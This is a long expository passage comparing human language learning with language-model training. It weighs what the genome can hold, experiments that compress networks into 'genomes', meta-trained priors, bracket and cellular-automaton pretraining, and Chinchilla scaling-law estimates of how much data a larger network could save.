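A language model's weights start as random numbers, whereas a baby is born with a brain that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If selection did part of what pretraining does for a model, a count of human training data that begins at birth leaves out most of the training.

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who later led Tesla's self-driving work, compares pretraining to evolution in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that engineers can't repeat. He gives the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother a few minutes after birth. It has had no time to learn this, so most of the skill must be built in.

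In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) treats evolution as an outer loop, in which the number of offspring serves as a crude reward, and learning within a lifetime as an inner loop. Training a network from random weights has to accomplish what both loops do. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as supervised learning for training on labelled examples.

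It makes more sense to measure evolution's contribution by how much of its result a baby can inherit, which has to fit into the genome, than to count evolution's data as one counts tokens. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) estimates that evolution took about 10⁵⁰ biochemical operations, compared with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits of training data for a language model. But a chemical reaction in a cell is not a piece of data, and few of those reactions can have affected how a baby learns to talk.

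### The size of the inheritance

DNA is a string of chemical letters of four kinds, so each letter holds at most 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes. A baby gets one copy from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little. Patel's figure in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is 3 gigabytes, which is the genome's size if each letter is stored as a whole byte.

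| | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| The 1–2 per cent of the genome that codes for proteins | About 0.01 |
| The whole human genome | 0.8 |
| A leading model with 5 trillion weights, at 2 bytes each | 10,000 |
| A list of every connection in a human brain | 460,000 |

The model's size is Patel's rough estimate, and the last row follows Zador's calculation. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections in total. Identifying one neuron takes about 37 bits, so listing which neuron each connection leads to would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, not counting connection strengths. That is 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and even one bit per neuron would take 16 times its capacity.

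A genome can be large enough to specify every connection in a very small brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a roundworm with 302 neurons. A table showing which of them connect takes about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million. Zador notes that worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

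The human genome can't contain a pretrained model either. In the Karpathy interview, Patel calculates that a version of Meta's Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has room in its weights for only 0.07 bits per token. At that rate, the whole genome could hold what such a model stores from about 90 billion tokens, or 0.3 per cent of a 30-trillion-token training set. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain.

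Patel concludes that evolution found something like the settings and goals of the learning process, while the equivalent of pretraining still happens after birth. Karpathy mostly agrees, but points out that pretraining both fills a model with facts and builds the general machinery for recognising and continuing patterns that in-context learning relies on. Nobody thinks babies inherit facts like those of case law, so the genome should be compared with the machinery alone, and nobody knows how many of a model's terabytes that machinery takes up.

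A short description can still be a strong prior. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. Image-recognition networks improved enormously when engineers made them detect the same features everywhere in a picture, which takes very little code. In Chomsky's English questions, a learner that can already represent both rules needs only one bit to prefer moving the main clause's "is", yet small GPT-2 models failed to learn that preference from 50 million words. The ability to represent clauses would take more bits, but there is no reason to think it would take gigabytes.

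### Behaviour that animals don't have to learn

Zador thinks most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

Selection favours inborn skills because an animal that must spend its first month learning may not survive that long. Learning is an advantage when the surroundings vary too much for a fixed response to work. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows. Inborn abilities often guide learning. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so they inherit the ability to make maps but not the maps themselves. Monkeys that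 have never seen a face prefer faces at first sight, but they still have to learn to tell individuals apart.

Zador suggests that language may work the same way, with inborn circuits that help children quickly learn the words and grammar of a particular language. He doesn't say what the circuits contain. The animal examples are also weaker evidence about the data gap than about instinct, because babies aren't born speaking. To explain the gap, children would have to inherit a way of learning language from few words, rather than a finished skill.

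Zador calls the limit on what the genome can pass on the "genomic bottleneck". He thinks it may be useful, because a short set of rules has no room for details specific to one animal's life, so what gets through should be general. He points out that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so the human genome could have been larger. Lack of space may not have been the main obstacle, though, since a mother who has learned a language has no way to encode it in the DNA of her eggs.

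### Compressing a network into a genome

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues built an artificial bottleneck from two networks. The large one performed a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and the small one represented the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ones and zeros. The small network took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them.

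The team trained the large network for a while and then trained the small one to reproduce its connections. They rebuilt the large network from the small one's output and repeated the cycle. Because the small network had far fewer weights, it could succeed only by finding regularities in those connections. The table shows how well the rebuilt networks did before further training. Random weights would score 10 per cent on both tasks.

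| Task | Compression | Correct before further training (%) | Correct after ordinary full training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94 | 98 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79 | 98 |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76 | 89 |
| Small colour photographs | 361-fold | 56 | 89 |

In a video game about shooting down enemy ships, the rebuilt network played almost perfectly from the start, even at about 3,500-fold compression. These ratios are far below the brain's 600,000. But the minimum size of the small network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks could in principle be compressed much more.

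The photograph network began with a higher score, but to the team's surprise, compression did not make it learn faster. It improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that starting score by training.

The results on new tasks were mixed. A network rebuilt from the digit genome was slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothes. The photograph genome was 92 times smaller than the trained network, but it helped with reading house numbers as much as copying all of that network's weights did. When the team passed on only the first layer, the one nearest the picture, the new network got half the answers right after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied that layer directly. Passing on only the last two layers slowed learning. An inheritance that helped with language would have to resemble the first layer, since it must be useful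 for whatever language a child hears.

The method also has an advantage over natural selection, because each cycle puts what the large network has learned back into its genome. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, but argue that selection can have a similar effect: if quick learners of a useful behaviour have more offspring, later generations may need less and less practice until the behaviour is inborn. Their experiments show that a small genome can hold a skill, but not how long selection would take to produce that genome.

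More recent experiments also generate wiring from compact descriptions. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to produce the connections between the modules of a larger one. The larger network had to track whether the last several digits it had seen contained an odd or even number of ones. This method needed far fewer trained weights than training the connections directly, and when modules were small, the resulting networks were more robust to random damage. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), networks grown from a compact genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones, though the comparison included only 65 competent random networks. Neither result measures how much data an inherited structure saves.

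### What a genome could supply

Wiring rules are the easiest kind of inheritance to picture. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a scheme in which a few genes determine all the connections in a network. In one reading of it, each neuron has some of the genes switched on, and a small table of rules gives the strength of the connection for each pair of genes. For *n* neurons and *g* genes, the full table of connections is the product of three smaller ones:

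connections (*n* × *n*) = sending neurons' genes (*n* × *g*) × rules (*g* × *g*) × receiving neurons' genes (*g* × *n*)

With 1,000 neurons and 10 genes, 20,100 numbers specify a million connections. Only 100 of them are rules, and the other 20,000 record which genes are on in which neuron. A real genome has no room for such a record, so cells have to take on their identities as the brain grows.

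The genome also has to supply a learning rule, the procedure by which experience changes the brain's connections. This too could be short, since the program that trains a network is tiny compared with the network. A rule that got more out of each sentence could explain the data gap in both grammar and knowledge. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern doubts that the brain has such a rule. The rules researchers have proposed for the brain do no better than backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust a network's weights, and often do worse. But the brain's actual rule may not be among those proposals.

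The genome can specify a larger brain with few instructions, since a larger brain can repeat an existing design. Larger networks also usually need fewer examples to learn. Gwern writes that the human brain looks increasingly like a scaled-up primate brain, and that the search for major new mutations behind human intelligence has failed.

Genes also control when parts of the brain develop. Karpathy thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is maturation. Maturation could explain some of the acceleration that Frank found in toddlers' word learning, in which case the acceleration would be partly inherited. A developmental timetable could also present the brain with different problems at different ages. BabyLM entrants gained little from sorting text from easy to hard, but sorting text doesn't change the learner as development does.

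### Marblestone's case for innate rewards

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, thinks AI researchers have neglected what the brain is trained to do (Patel's interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). A language model is pretrained on one simple goal, but Marblestone's hunch is that evolution gave the brain many specific goals and rewards, which switch on in different areas at different stages of development.

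He draws on a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part made up of older regions such as the brainstem. The steering part has inborn reactions and simple senses of its own. For example, it might make a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards her. Cells in the learning part then learn to predict the flinch, using everything else she knows. Eventually, hearing that there is a spider on her back is enough to alarm her. The genome had to contain only the reaction and a way of learning to predict it, not the word "spider".

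Such an inheritance could easily fit into the genome. Patel says that a reward function can be a single line of computer code, so a thousand of them would take up little space.

Marblestone's evidence comes from surveys of cell types, especially in mice, which found many more specialised types in the steering regions than in the cortex. He reasons that a circuit that has to work without learning needs cells that recognise the right partners chemically, whereas the cortex can repeat one design and learn the details from experience.

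The surveys support his claim about where inborn wiring is, but they don't show that this wiring makes learning more efficient. A region that controls hunger would need specialised cells whether or not they helped with learning. One simple inborn reward is not enough, since Dubey and colleagues' game-playing program had a reward for novelty and still needed far more actions than people. Marblestone has in mind a large set of rewards that evolution has tuned to one another, which nobody has built.

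A liking for voices and eye contact could make babies attend to people who talk to them. But as with the live speakers in Kuhl and colleagues' experiment, this attention may explain why babies learn from speech at all, but not why they need less of it than a model does.

### How much selection can add in a generation

A chimpanzee inherits nearly everything that a person does, yet it doesn't learn to talk by listening to people. So the hundreds of millions of years of evolution the two species share can't explain human language on their own. The difference must come from genetic changes since the two lineages separated, some six or seven million years ago, and selection can have added only a limited amount in that time.

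In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura measured genetic information by how unlikely a genome would be to arise by chance. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) uses a similar idea. If selection fixes 100 letters of DNA that would otherwise have been random, it has added 200 bits. Letters that selection doesn't affect add nothing, because they would probably come out differently if evolution ran again.

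They proved that, in several standard models of populations,

information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the size of the population, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C*, the cost of selection, measures how much individuals differ in their expected number of offspring. It can't be larger than the variance in relative fitness, which is itself limited because no animal can have fewer than zero offspring or more than its body allows.

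For example, in a population of 10,000 people with a cost of 0.1, selection can add at most 2 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 2,000 bits per generation. Over 300,000 years, or 12,000 generations of 25 years, that is at most 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes. The real gain must be much smaller, because selection also acts on immunity, diet and everything else that affects survival, and some of it only removes harmful mutations. The formula also includes information about how common each genetic variant is in the population, which no single baby inherits.

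The genomes provide another limit. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 35 million single letters, not counting stretches that one species has gained or lost. If half of these changes happened in the human line and selection had favored every one, they would hold 35 million bits at two bits per letter, or about 4 megabytes, but most of them probably had no effect.

This is still a lot of room for rules. A long novel takes up about one megabyte, so lack of space doesn't rule out inherited knowledge of grammar. Hledík and colleagues also found that selection adds information most efficiently when it acts weakly on many places in the genome. That weakens Gwern's point about the missing mutations, because an inherited talent for language could consist of thousands of small changes.

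### Whether genes adapted to language or language to brains

In 1990 the psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued that the human capacity for grammar is a biological adaptation, like the eye. Grammar has many parts that work together to turn a thought about who did what to whom into a string of sounds, and natural selection is the only known explanation for such complex design. If people who communicated slightly better had more children, knowledge of how languages work could have built up gradually in the genome.

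Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in 2008 that languages have adapted to the human brain more than the reverse. Constructions that are hard to learn or use tend to die out, so the languages that survive suit the memory, hearing and habits of thought that people already had. Christiansen and Chater doubt that genes could have kept up with languages, which can change a great deal in a thousand years. A gene that made one word order easier to learn would often have stopped being useful before it could spread. And if genes had adapted to local languages, children would learn the language of their ancestors best, but a baby of any ancestry learns whichever language she grows up with.

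Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith tested the idea in the laboratory in 2008. They asked people to learn made-up names for coloured shapes that moved in different ways, and then to name a set of shapes that included some they had not seen. The next person learned from those answers, mistakes included, and so on down a chain of ten people. The languages became easier to learn. When the researchers also removed words that stood for more than one thing, the names came to have parts for colour, shape and movement, though nobody had planned this.

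On this view, a child guesses well about language because earlier children made the same guesses. In the number-guessing game described earlier, she would be looking for a number chosen by someone who thinks as she does, so a few hints might be enough. A network with different biases would need more hints. The advantage requires only general biases that the child shares with other people, not knowledge of language in the genome.

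The argument from rapid change is strongest for arbitrary details such as word order. All languages have words and combine them into larger units, and such stable features would have given genes time to adapt. In simulations that Chater, Florencia Reali and Christiansen published in 2009, genes could adapt only to highly stable features of language. Small genetic changes can also spread quickly. The one that lets many European adults digest milk became common within the last ten thousand years.

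Under both views, children could inherit a preference for grammatical rules based on phrases over rules based on counting words. The views differ on whether this preference evolved for language. For the data gap, the preference's origin matters less than its strength, and neither view includes an estimate of how many fewer words a child needs to hear because of it.

### What babies know about objects and agents

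Children might also inherit nonlinguistic knowledge that helps with language. Frank mentions the theory that babies are born with core knowledge of objects, agents and events. He contrasts it with theories in which the brain's design lets babies acquire such knowledge very quickly.

In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies had lost interest, the block was removed and they saw either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. They looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests they had expected one object. But when Alan Slater and colleagues repeated the experiment with newborns, the babies looked longer at the whole rod, as though they had seen two objects in the original display.

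The human ability therefore seems to appear a month or two after birth, through either learning or maturation. Chicks allow a stricter test because experimenters can control everything they have seen. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara reported in 1995 that young chicks raised with a partly hidden triangle preferred a complete triangle to a fragmented one. A brain can evidently treat a partly hidden shape as whole with very little experience, though this doesn't prove that human brains do.

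The evidence about agents is similar. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed nine-month-olds a hand repeatedly reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. The babies looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached to a new place for the same one, so they had apparently noticed which toy the person wanted. They did not react this way when an inanimate object touched the toy. Younger babies may need practice. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds sticky mittens that let them pick up toys. Afterwards these babies also responded to the goal of somebody else's reach, while three-month-olds who had not yet used the mittens did not.

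Looking times are indirect evidence, and these results fit a brain prepared to learn about objects and goals at least as well as one born with that knowledge. Either could reduce the number of words a child needs. A baby who divides the scene into objects has fewer possible meanings to consider when someone says "cup", and one who understands what people are trying to do is more likely to work out who did what in a sentence. But chicks also seem to perceive whole objects and never learn to talk, so this kind of knowledge can be only part of the explanation.

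### Naming what was inherited

An evolutionary explanation of why children learn language from so few words should identify what people inherit, show that it fits in the genome and that selection had time to put it there, and estimate how many fewer words a child needs because of it. Without these details, crediting evolution may be correct, but it only moves the question from childhood to prehistory.

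The last of these is missing for every candidate. Researchers can't compare ordinary children with children who lack the inheritance, because no such children exist. But they can give one language model a candidate inheritance, withhold it from another, and train both on the same words. Kotar and Tuckute (2025) tried this in *Model Connectomes* by passing a wiring pattern down through generations of language models.

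## Networks given a head start before they see language

McCoy and Griffiths (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They wrote the network's inheritance down as a set of probabilities, so they could state its content exactly. It gave the network a preference for patterns with short descriptions, and they then trained the network on English that parents had spoken to their children. Other teams have trained networks on strings of brackets or grids of changing cells before any text. A bigger brain is another possible inheritance.

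### A prior made of small languages

A Bayesian prior is the probability that a learner gives to each hypothesis before seeing any data. McCoy and Griffiths based theirs on a program that Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi published in 2022. Each hypothesis is an artificial language, a set of strings that follow a rule. The rules combine a few ingredients, such as putting symbols in order, choosing between two symbols and repeating something. For example, "an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B" allows strings such as ACF, ACB and ACCF. Rules with fewer ingredients have a higher prior probability.

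To transfer this prior to a network, McCoy and Griffiths repeated four steps 25,000 times:

1. Draw a language from the prior, and two sets of strings from that language.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the first set.
3. Test the copy on the second set.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a fresh copy would do better after the same training.

This is called meta-training. It gives the original network starting weights from which it can learn many languages quickly, rather than teaching it any one language. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time. The method worked less well with transformers, the design behind today's chatbots.

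McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 artificial languages. The meta-trained network needed about as many examples as Yang and Piantadosi's program, while an ordinary network, which starts from random weights, needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network took at most five minutes per language. The program took between a minute and a week, and could not have handled English.

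### How many English words the prior saved

The English text contained 8.6 million words, which an average child hears in about 15 months at Frank's rate. McCoy and Griffiths measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts better. A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The meta-trained network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75.

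They point out that a prior helps little when the training text is large and resembles the test. An earlier version of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023), gives results for less text. With half the words, the scores were 22.7 and 23.4. The score improved most, from 57.4 to 51.2, for a small network trained on a thirty-second of the text, or about two weeks of listening.

These scores give a rough estimate of how many words meta-training saved. Going from half the text to all of it lowered the ordinary network's perplexity from 23.4 to 19.75. If each 1 per cent of extra text lowers perplexity by the same percentage, the ordinary network would need about 13 per cent more words to match the meta-trained one at the halfway point, and only about 2 per cent more with the full text, an amount a child hears in nine days. The prior therefore saved very little data in English, although it had cut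 the number of examples needed in artificial languages by nine tenths.

The prior may have been a poor match for English. The artificial languages had at most ten symbols, whereas the English text had about 17,000 distinct words. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a network needs some English text just to adapt its prior to the language. A prior closer to real languages might save more data.

On minimal pairs, the meta-trained network did slightly better on all four collections. On two of them, most of the gain came from sentences that repeat a structure, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue." Without these sentences, the advantage disappeared on one collection and shrank to half a percentage point on the other. Repetition was one ingredient of the prior, and networks whose prior lacked it did worse on these sentences on average. The meta-trained network also got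 better at predicting a sentence it had just read. McCoy and Griffiths had expected this improvement to come from an ingredient for copying strings, but removing that ingredient made no difference.

### What the starting weights contain

The network may have acquired something simpler than a preference for short rules, such as an ability to do something like counting. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) meta-trained networks on 5,000 artificial languages. Whether they favoured simple or complex languages made no clear difference. Some networks meta-trained on a single language did as well as those meta-trained on 5,000, provided that the language required something like counting, as in a run of As followed by the same number of Bs and then the same number of Cs. A related type of network that can't learn to count gained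 nothing from meta-training.

Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training builds useful mechanisms, such as counters, into the weights. They did not look for a counter inside the networks or test the networks on English. If they are right, the equivalent for a child would be to inherit a few basic abilities rather than a ranking of possible grammars, and those abilities might need less room in the genome.

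In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that starting weights are not a prior. In a Bayesian learner, the prior counts against unlikely hypotheses throughout learning. McCoy and Griffiths's network only starts with helpful weights, and further training can undo the advantage. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued the training, the network got better on its training strings and worse on new ones. An inherited bias that helps a child with grammar would presumably have to survive years of further learning.

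Well and colleagues also found that the original test used only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which were in the training examples. They trained the network on 1,000 strings of As followed by equally many Bs, none with more than 16 As. It predicted the end of the string correctly for up to 38 As, then began to predict it too early. Yang and Piantadosi's program learned the exact rule, which works for any length. The network didn't, though it did generalise to strings more than twice as long as any it was trained on.

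Another critique, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, compares the inherited prior to Chomsky's universal grammar and argues that the simulations don't show rapid learning of English. That argument seems fair given the estimates above. The comparison is more doubtful, because a preference for short rules could apply just as well to music or tool use.

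### Brackets before English

A simpler method is to train a network on artificial material in the ordinary way and then continue with text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers and strings of brackets in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. In one language, brackets must close in the reverse of the order they opened, as in "([{}])". In another, each bracket must close eventually, but the pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". Human languages mostly nest their phrases, though a few constructions cross, for instance in Swiss German.

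Training on crossing brackets before language helped most. A network with a billion weights that started this way needed 33 per cent fewer tokens to predict text as well as an ordinary network trained on about 1.6 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues counted the brackets as training data when they calculated this saving.

In smaller networks, practice on more text did not raise grammar scores, but practice on each of the four artificial languages did. Practice on random strings made the networks worse at predicting text. Practice with crossing brackets helped most at the shortest length Hu and colleagues tried, about 30 million tokens. They suggest that a useful artificial language must have dependencies like those in human sentences and be one that transformers can learn reliably. The parts of the network that learned to match brackets remained important for grammar after training on English.

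### Grids of changing cells

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used material that looks nothing like language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, each according to the state of its neighbours. Their grids were 12 by 12 cells, and each cell had ten possible states. A small network with random weights set each cell's next state based on the cell and its eight neighbours, with very little randomness. Each sequence of grids had its own random network and therefore its own rule.

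Many such rules produce dull patterns. To filter these out, Lee and colleagues compressed each sequence with gzip, a file-compression program, and kept it only if the compressed file was more than half the original size. They then cut every grid into 36 squares of four cells. Each cell has ten possible states, so a square can form 10,000 patterns, and each pattern became a token. A transformer learned to predict the next token in sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 54 grids. Because the rule differed from sequence to sequence, the transformer had to infer it from the earlier grids, which is a form of in-context learning.

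After training a network on 164 million of these grid tokens, Lee and colleagues replaced the layers that read and write tokens and trained the network on web text, mathematics or computer code. In the main comparisons, networks that started with grids had 4 to 6 per cent lower perplexity than ordinary networks and reached the ordinary networks' final score 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. The largest network, with 3 billion weights, was 1.6 times as fast, which means it needed about 61 billion tokens, including the grids, instead of 98 billion. Each grid token therefore replaced more than 200 tokens of text. Training first on ten times as many tokens of text (1.6 billion) helped less than training first on the grids.

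To find the source of the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the network before training it on text. Resetting the attention layers, which let a network use earlier tokens when predicting the next one, hurt performance most. The layers that process each position separately were less useful. Keeping their grid-trained weights made the network worse on web text and made no difference on code. Networks trained on grids also had 22 times as many attention units that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token, a step in copying whatever followed it.

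This fits Karpathy's distinction between the facts in a model's weights and its general machinery for continuing patterns. The grids contain no facts about the world, so only the machinery can have carried over. But the experiments used billions of tokens of text, and the saving might be different with the few tens of millions that a child gets. Gains on reasoning tests were also modest. On one set of school mathematics problems, the share that a network solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

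### Size as an inheritance

Larger networks usually learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any current model if each synapse, or connection between neurons, counts as a weight. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with roughly 5 trillion weights in a leading model. Knoche uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion weights. He argues that evolution could give children larger brains, which use more energy, but not many more years of experience. On his account, evolution would naturally produce a huge network that learns from little data.

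A scaling law makes it possible to calculate how much data size could save. In 2022 the DeepMind team that built Chinchilla fitted this formula to more than 400 language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's average error in predicting a token.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data.
- A and B set how much error comes from limited size and limited data.
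- α and β set how quickly those two parts shrink as N and D grow.

Suppose a developer has split a fixed amount of computing power between size and data in the best way. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so making the model 1 per cent larger means using about 1 per cent less data. At the best split, such a change no longer helps, so what the model would gain from size exactly equals what it would lose from data:

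α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size part of the error is therefore β/α times the data part, and together they are 1 + β/α times the data part. Now make the network infinitely large. The size part disappears, so the data part can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the total error is back where it was. Since the data part is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

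DeepMind's constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that this fit was faulty because the fitting program had stopped too early and the published constants had been rounded too much. Their corrected values, about 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β, give 7.1. The same reasoning works for finite increases in size.

| Increase in size | Data shrinks by (original constants) | Data shrinks by (corrected constants) |
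|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Infinite | 8.5 | 7.1 |

Patel rounds the limit to ten and concludes that size can't explain a difference by a factor of thousands or millions. By his figures, the brain is only 20 times as large as a leading model, so it should need about a quarter as much data.

The limit is higher for models that are small relative to the amount of text they are trained on, which developers often build because they are cheap to run. The Llama model that served as a teacher in BabyLM has 8 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, an infinitely large network could match it with 55 times less text using the original constants, or about 170 times less using the corrected ones. With either set of constants, the network would still need at least 90 billion tokens, about 170 times what a well-read twenty-year-old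 has encountered.

Knoche makes a similar point about cars. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion weights, so the driving network may need an enormous amount of data partly because it is so small.

### Synapses and weights

Counting a synapse as one weight is only a convention. In a 2021 study that Knoche cites, imitating a single simulated brain cell in detail took an artificial network of five to eight layers, which suggests that a synapse is equivalent to many weights. But nobody tested how many brain cells it would take to imitate an artificial network. Much of the cell's complexity may also be irrelevant to what it computes. Similarly, engineers may describe a transistor with 22 parameters, though in a computer it only has to switch on and off.

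Other differences make the brain's synapse count look too high. An image network can use one set of weights to detect an edge anywhere in a picture, whereas the brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern notes that children can lose half their brain to surgery and still develop remarkably well, and that ravens and parrots do a great deal with very small brains. These cases suggest that people have more synapses than their abilities require, though the extra ones might speed up learning.

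The number of weights assumed per synapse hardly affects the calculation. Even if each synapse counted as a thousand weights, the formula would still limit the saving to 8.5. The main uncertainty is whether the formula applies to anything like a brain.

### Beyond the range of the formula

DeepMind's models had between 70 million and 16 billion weights and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A brain with 100 trillion synapses is about 6,000 times as large as the largest model, while an average five-year-old has heard about a hundredth as much language as the smallest training set contained. No experiment seems to have tested the formula with a network that large and that little data.

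*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original advice on balancing model size and data holds up well, but this finding doesn't cover extremely unbalanced models. *Skaling* (2026) found that Chinchilla's formula usually does worse than a rival formula outside the range of the data used to fit them. In one set of results, its error for larger models was about three times the rival's. A better formula could make the saving larger or smaller.

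Gwern suspects that very large networks could behave very differently. He proposes training models with trillions of weights for relatively few steps, on small and varied datasets, while changing the weights by unusually large amounts at each step. Such a network might perform badly for most of its training and then settle on a solution that generalises as people do, though he calls this speculative. McCoy and Griffiths note that smaller networks sometimes do better when data is scarce.

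Byrnes grants that the idea of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent, but he doesn't believe it. Brains keep learning throughout life, and he thinks the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. If he is right, we can infer little from a scaling law for transformers about how much data a brain needs, and size alone wouldn't make a transformer learn like a brain.

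The formula also measures the wrong ability for this comparison, which is next-token prediction. Gwern points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at most other things. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large network trained on only the 400 million words a well-read twenty-year-old has encountered would have a perplexity of about 23, compared with 7 for Chinchilla. That is poor for a language model, but a person might not do any better. Equal prediction error therefore doesn't imply equal understanding, and a large brain might reduce the data needed for understanding by much more than the formula implies.

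### The savings beside the gap

The table gives each saving as the number of words a network needs without the head start, divided by the number it needs with the head start. The last two rows give the ratios that would have to be explained.

| Head start or comparison | Amount of text | Words needed without it, for each word with it |
|---|---|---|
| McCoy and Griffiths's prior | 8.6 million words | About 1.02 |
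| The same prior | 4.3 million words | About 1.13 |
| Hu and colleagues' brackets | 1.6 billion tokens | 1.5 |
| Lee and colleagues' grids | 4 to 98 billion tokens | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Infinite size, from a balanced model | Any, by the formula | 7.1 to 8.5 |
| Well-read twenty-year-old | 30 trillion tokens for the model | 56,000 |
| Average five-year-old | 30 trillion tokens for the model | 670,000 |

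If the best result from the grids could be combined with the full benefit of infinite size, the ratio for the twenty-year-old would fall about 14-fold, from 56,000 to about 4,000. Researchers have tried only a few head starts, none of them produced by millions of years of selection, so a much better one may exist. But it would have to be thousands of times better to close the remaining gap.

A much smaller saving would be enough for common grammar. BabyLM networks learn it from perhaps four times as many words as a child needs, and saving a third of those words would bring the ratio below three. Hu and colleagues achieved a saving of that size with more than a billion tokens of text. McCoy and Griffiths used no more words than a child could hear, and saved at most about 12 per cent by the estimates above.

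## Language models as models of populations rather than individuals

Even with the best of these head starts, a model would need thousands of times as many words as a well-read adult. Another way to repair the comparison is to keep the model as it is and compare it with many people instead of a single child. Researchers who favour this approach describe a language model as a model of a population, but they mean two different things by this.

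The lineage claim is that training corresponds to both evolution and childhood, so a model is fairly compared with a child together with a long line of ancestors. The community claim is that a model learns from text by millions of writers, so it describes how a whole community uses a language rather than how one member does. The claims are independent. A model could describe a community's language very well even if its training had nothing in common with evolution.

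### Training one model and choosing among many

Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, ask whether a model that needs extra text to make up for the time humans had to evolve is a good model of "humanity (generations of humans), not of humans". In their own account, which they call dual optimisation, a program adjusts one model's weights during training, while over the years researchers and companies try different designs, compare them on benchmarks and build on the best. They estimate that thousands of laboratories and companies have tested millions of models this way. They liken this selection of designs to natural selection, with designs surviving according to their benchmark scores.

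Today's designs are therefore far from random picks. Engineers kept transformers because they are good at learning language, so a transformer's success with English doesn't show that a learner with no preparation for language could do the same. As evidence against innate knowledge of language, Chemla and Nefdt would want researchers to draw learners at random from those with no bias towards language, and to show that these learners learn as children do from the same input. Chemla and Nefdt know of no attempt to do this.

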